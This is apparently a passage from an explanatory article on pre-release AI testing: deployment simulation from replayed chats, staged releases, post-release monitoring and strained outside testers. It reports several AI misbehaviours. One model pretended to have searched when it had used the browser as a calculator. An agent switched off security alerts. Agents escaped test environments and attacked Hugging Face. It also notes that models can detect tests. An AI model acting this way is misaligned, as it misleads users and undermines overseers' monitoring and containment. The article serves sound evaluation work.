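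More realistic detail may not help much if the task itself is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A tester at the postal company could invent a convincing name, address and parcel number for a customer, but the conversation would still look strange if that customer asked the assistant to delete the price list.

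### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations, to avoid invented scenarios as far as possible. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a judge model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded its real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

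OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 to simulate how models would behave in use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7.

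For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed most. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

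The replayed conversations also left out some of ChatGPT's real use, including business accounts and conversations with file attachments. A failure that occurs only with attachments would go undetected, as the postal assistant's trouble with customs forms did. Past conversations can't show how people will use a new feature, and a company that has never released an assistant has none to replay.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it recommends also using red-teaming and other targeted tests.

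Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 programming sessions by its employees. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared simulated sessions with real ones, it at first mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A stronger model might still notice inconsistencies that this judge missed.

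Outside testers usually can't see a company's conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI cautions that chats people agreed to share may not represent more sensitive uses.

### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small group and adds more users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product with a billion uses a day starts by sending 1% of them to the new model. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, it produces about 1,000 failures on the first day instead of 100,000. A thousand failures are enough for the company to notice the problem if it checks the replies. But at 1% of uses, a failure that occurs once in a billion uses would take 100 days to appear, on average. The first users may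 also differ from the rest, particularly if they volunteered.

A company can release a model to its own staff first and turn the failures they find into new tests. After one of its models misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI replayed those situations before redeploying the model. New monitoring caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged the ones the monitoring missed to be of low severity.

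After a full release, the company can keep sampling and grading replies. These come from real use, so the mix of inputs is right and there is no artificial scenario for the model to recognise. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached someone, which is too late when the failure could do large-scale harm. Even at the postal company, a customer given the wrong customs form may have lost a parcel before anyone there reads the conversation.

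Monitoring also misses failures, because customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain about it. When failures are rare, most of a judge's flags may be false alarms. The system being monitored can also cause the monitoring to fail. Infobae reports that an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, because it took the instruction to include the alerts.

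### Testers short of time

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some independent testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. If a tester can run 1,000 conversations a day, three weeks without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 7,000, but three days would give only 1 in 1,000.

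Larger tests also need more computing power, and some need expensive material. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that used serious software flaws nobody had made public. Its head, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

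Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says much of the strain arises because developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, an attempt to give outsiders better access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, and will publish their findings.

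Testing agents can also cause damage. A chatbot that fails a test only produces bad text, but an agent that can get out of its test environment can reach real organisations, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. If a setup mistake leaves a way out in one of every 10,000 runs, a suite of 100,000 runs will contain about ten with access to real systems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that testers should examine models during training, because a model can cause harm even then or in internal tests. Chan agrees that earlier tests, better isolation and monitoring all help, but he doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter than its testers.
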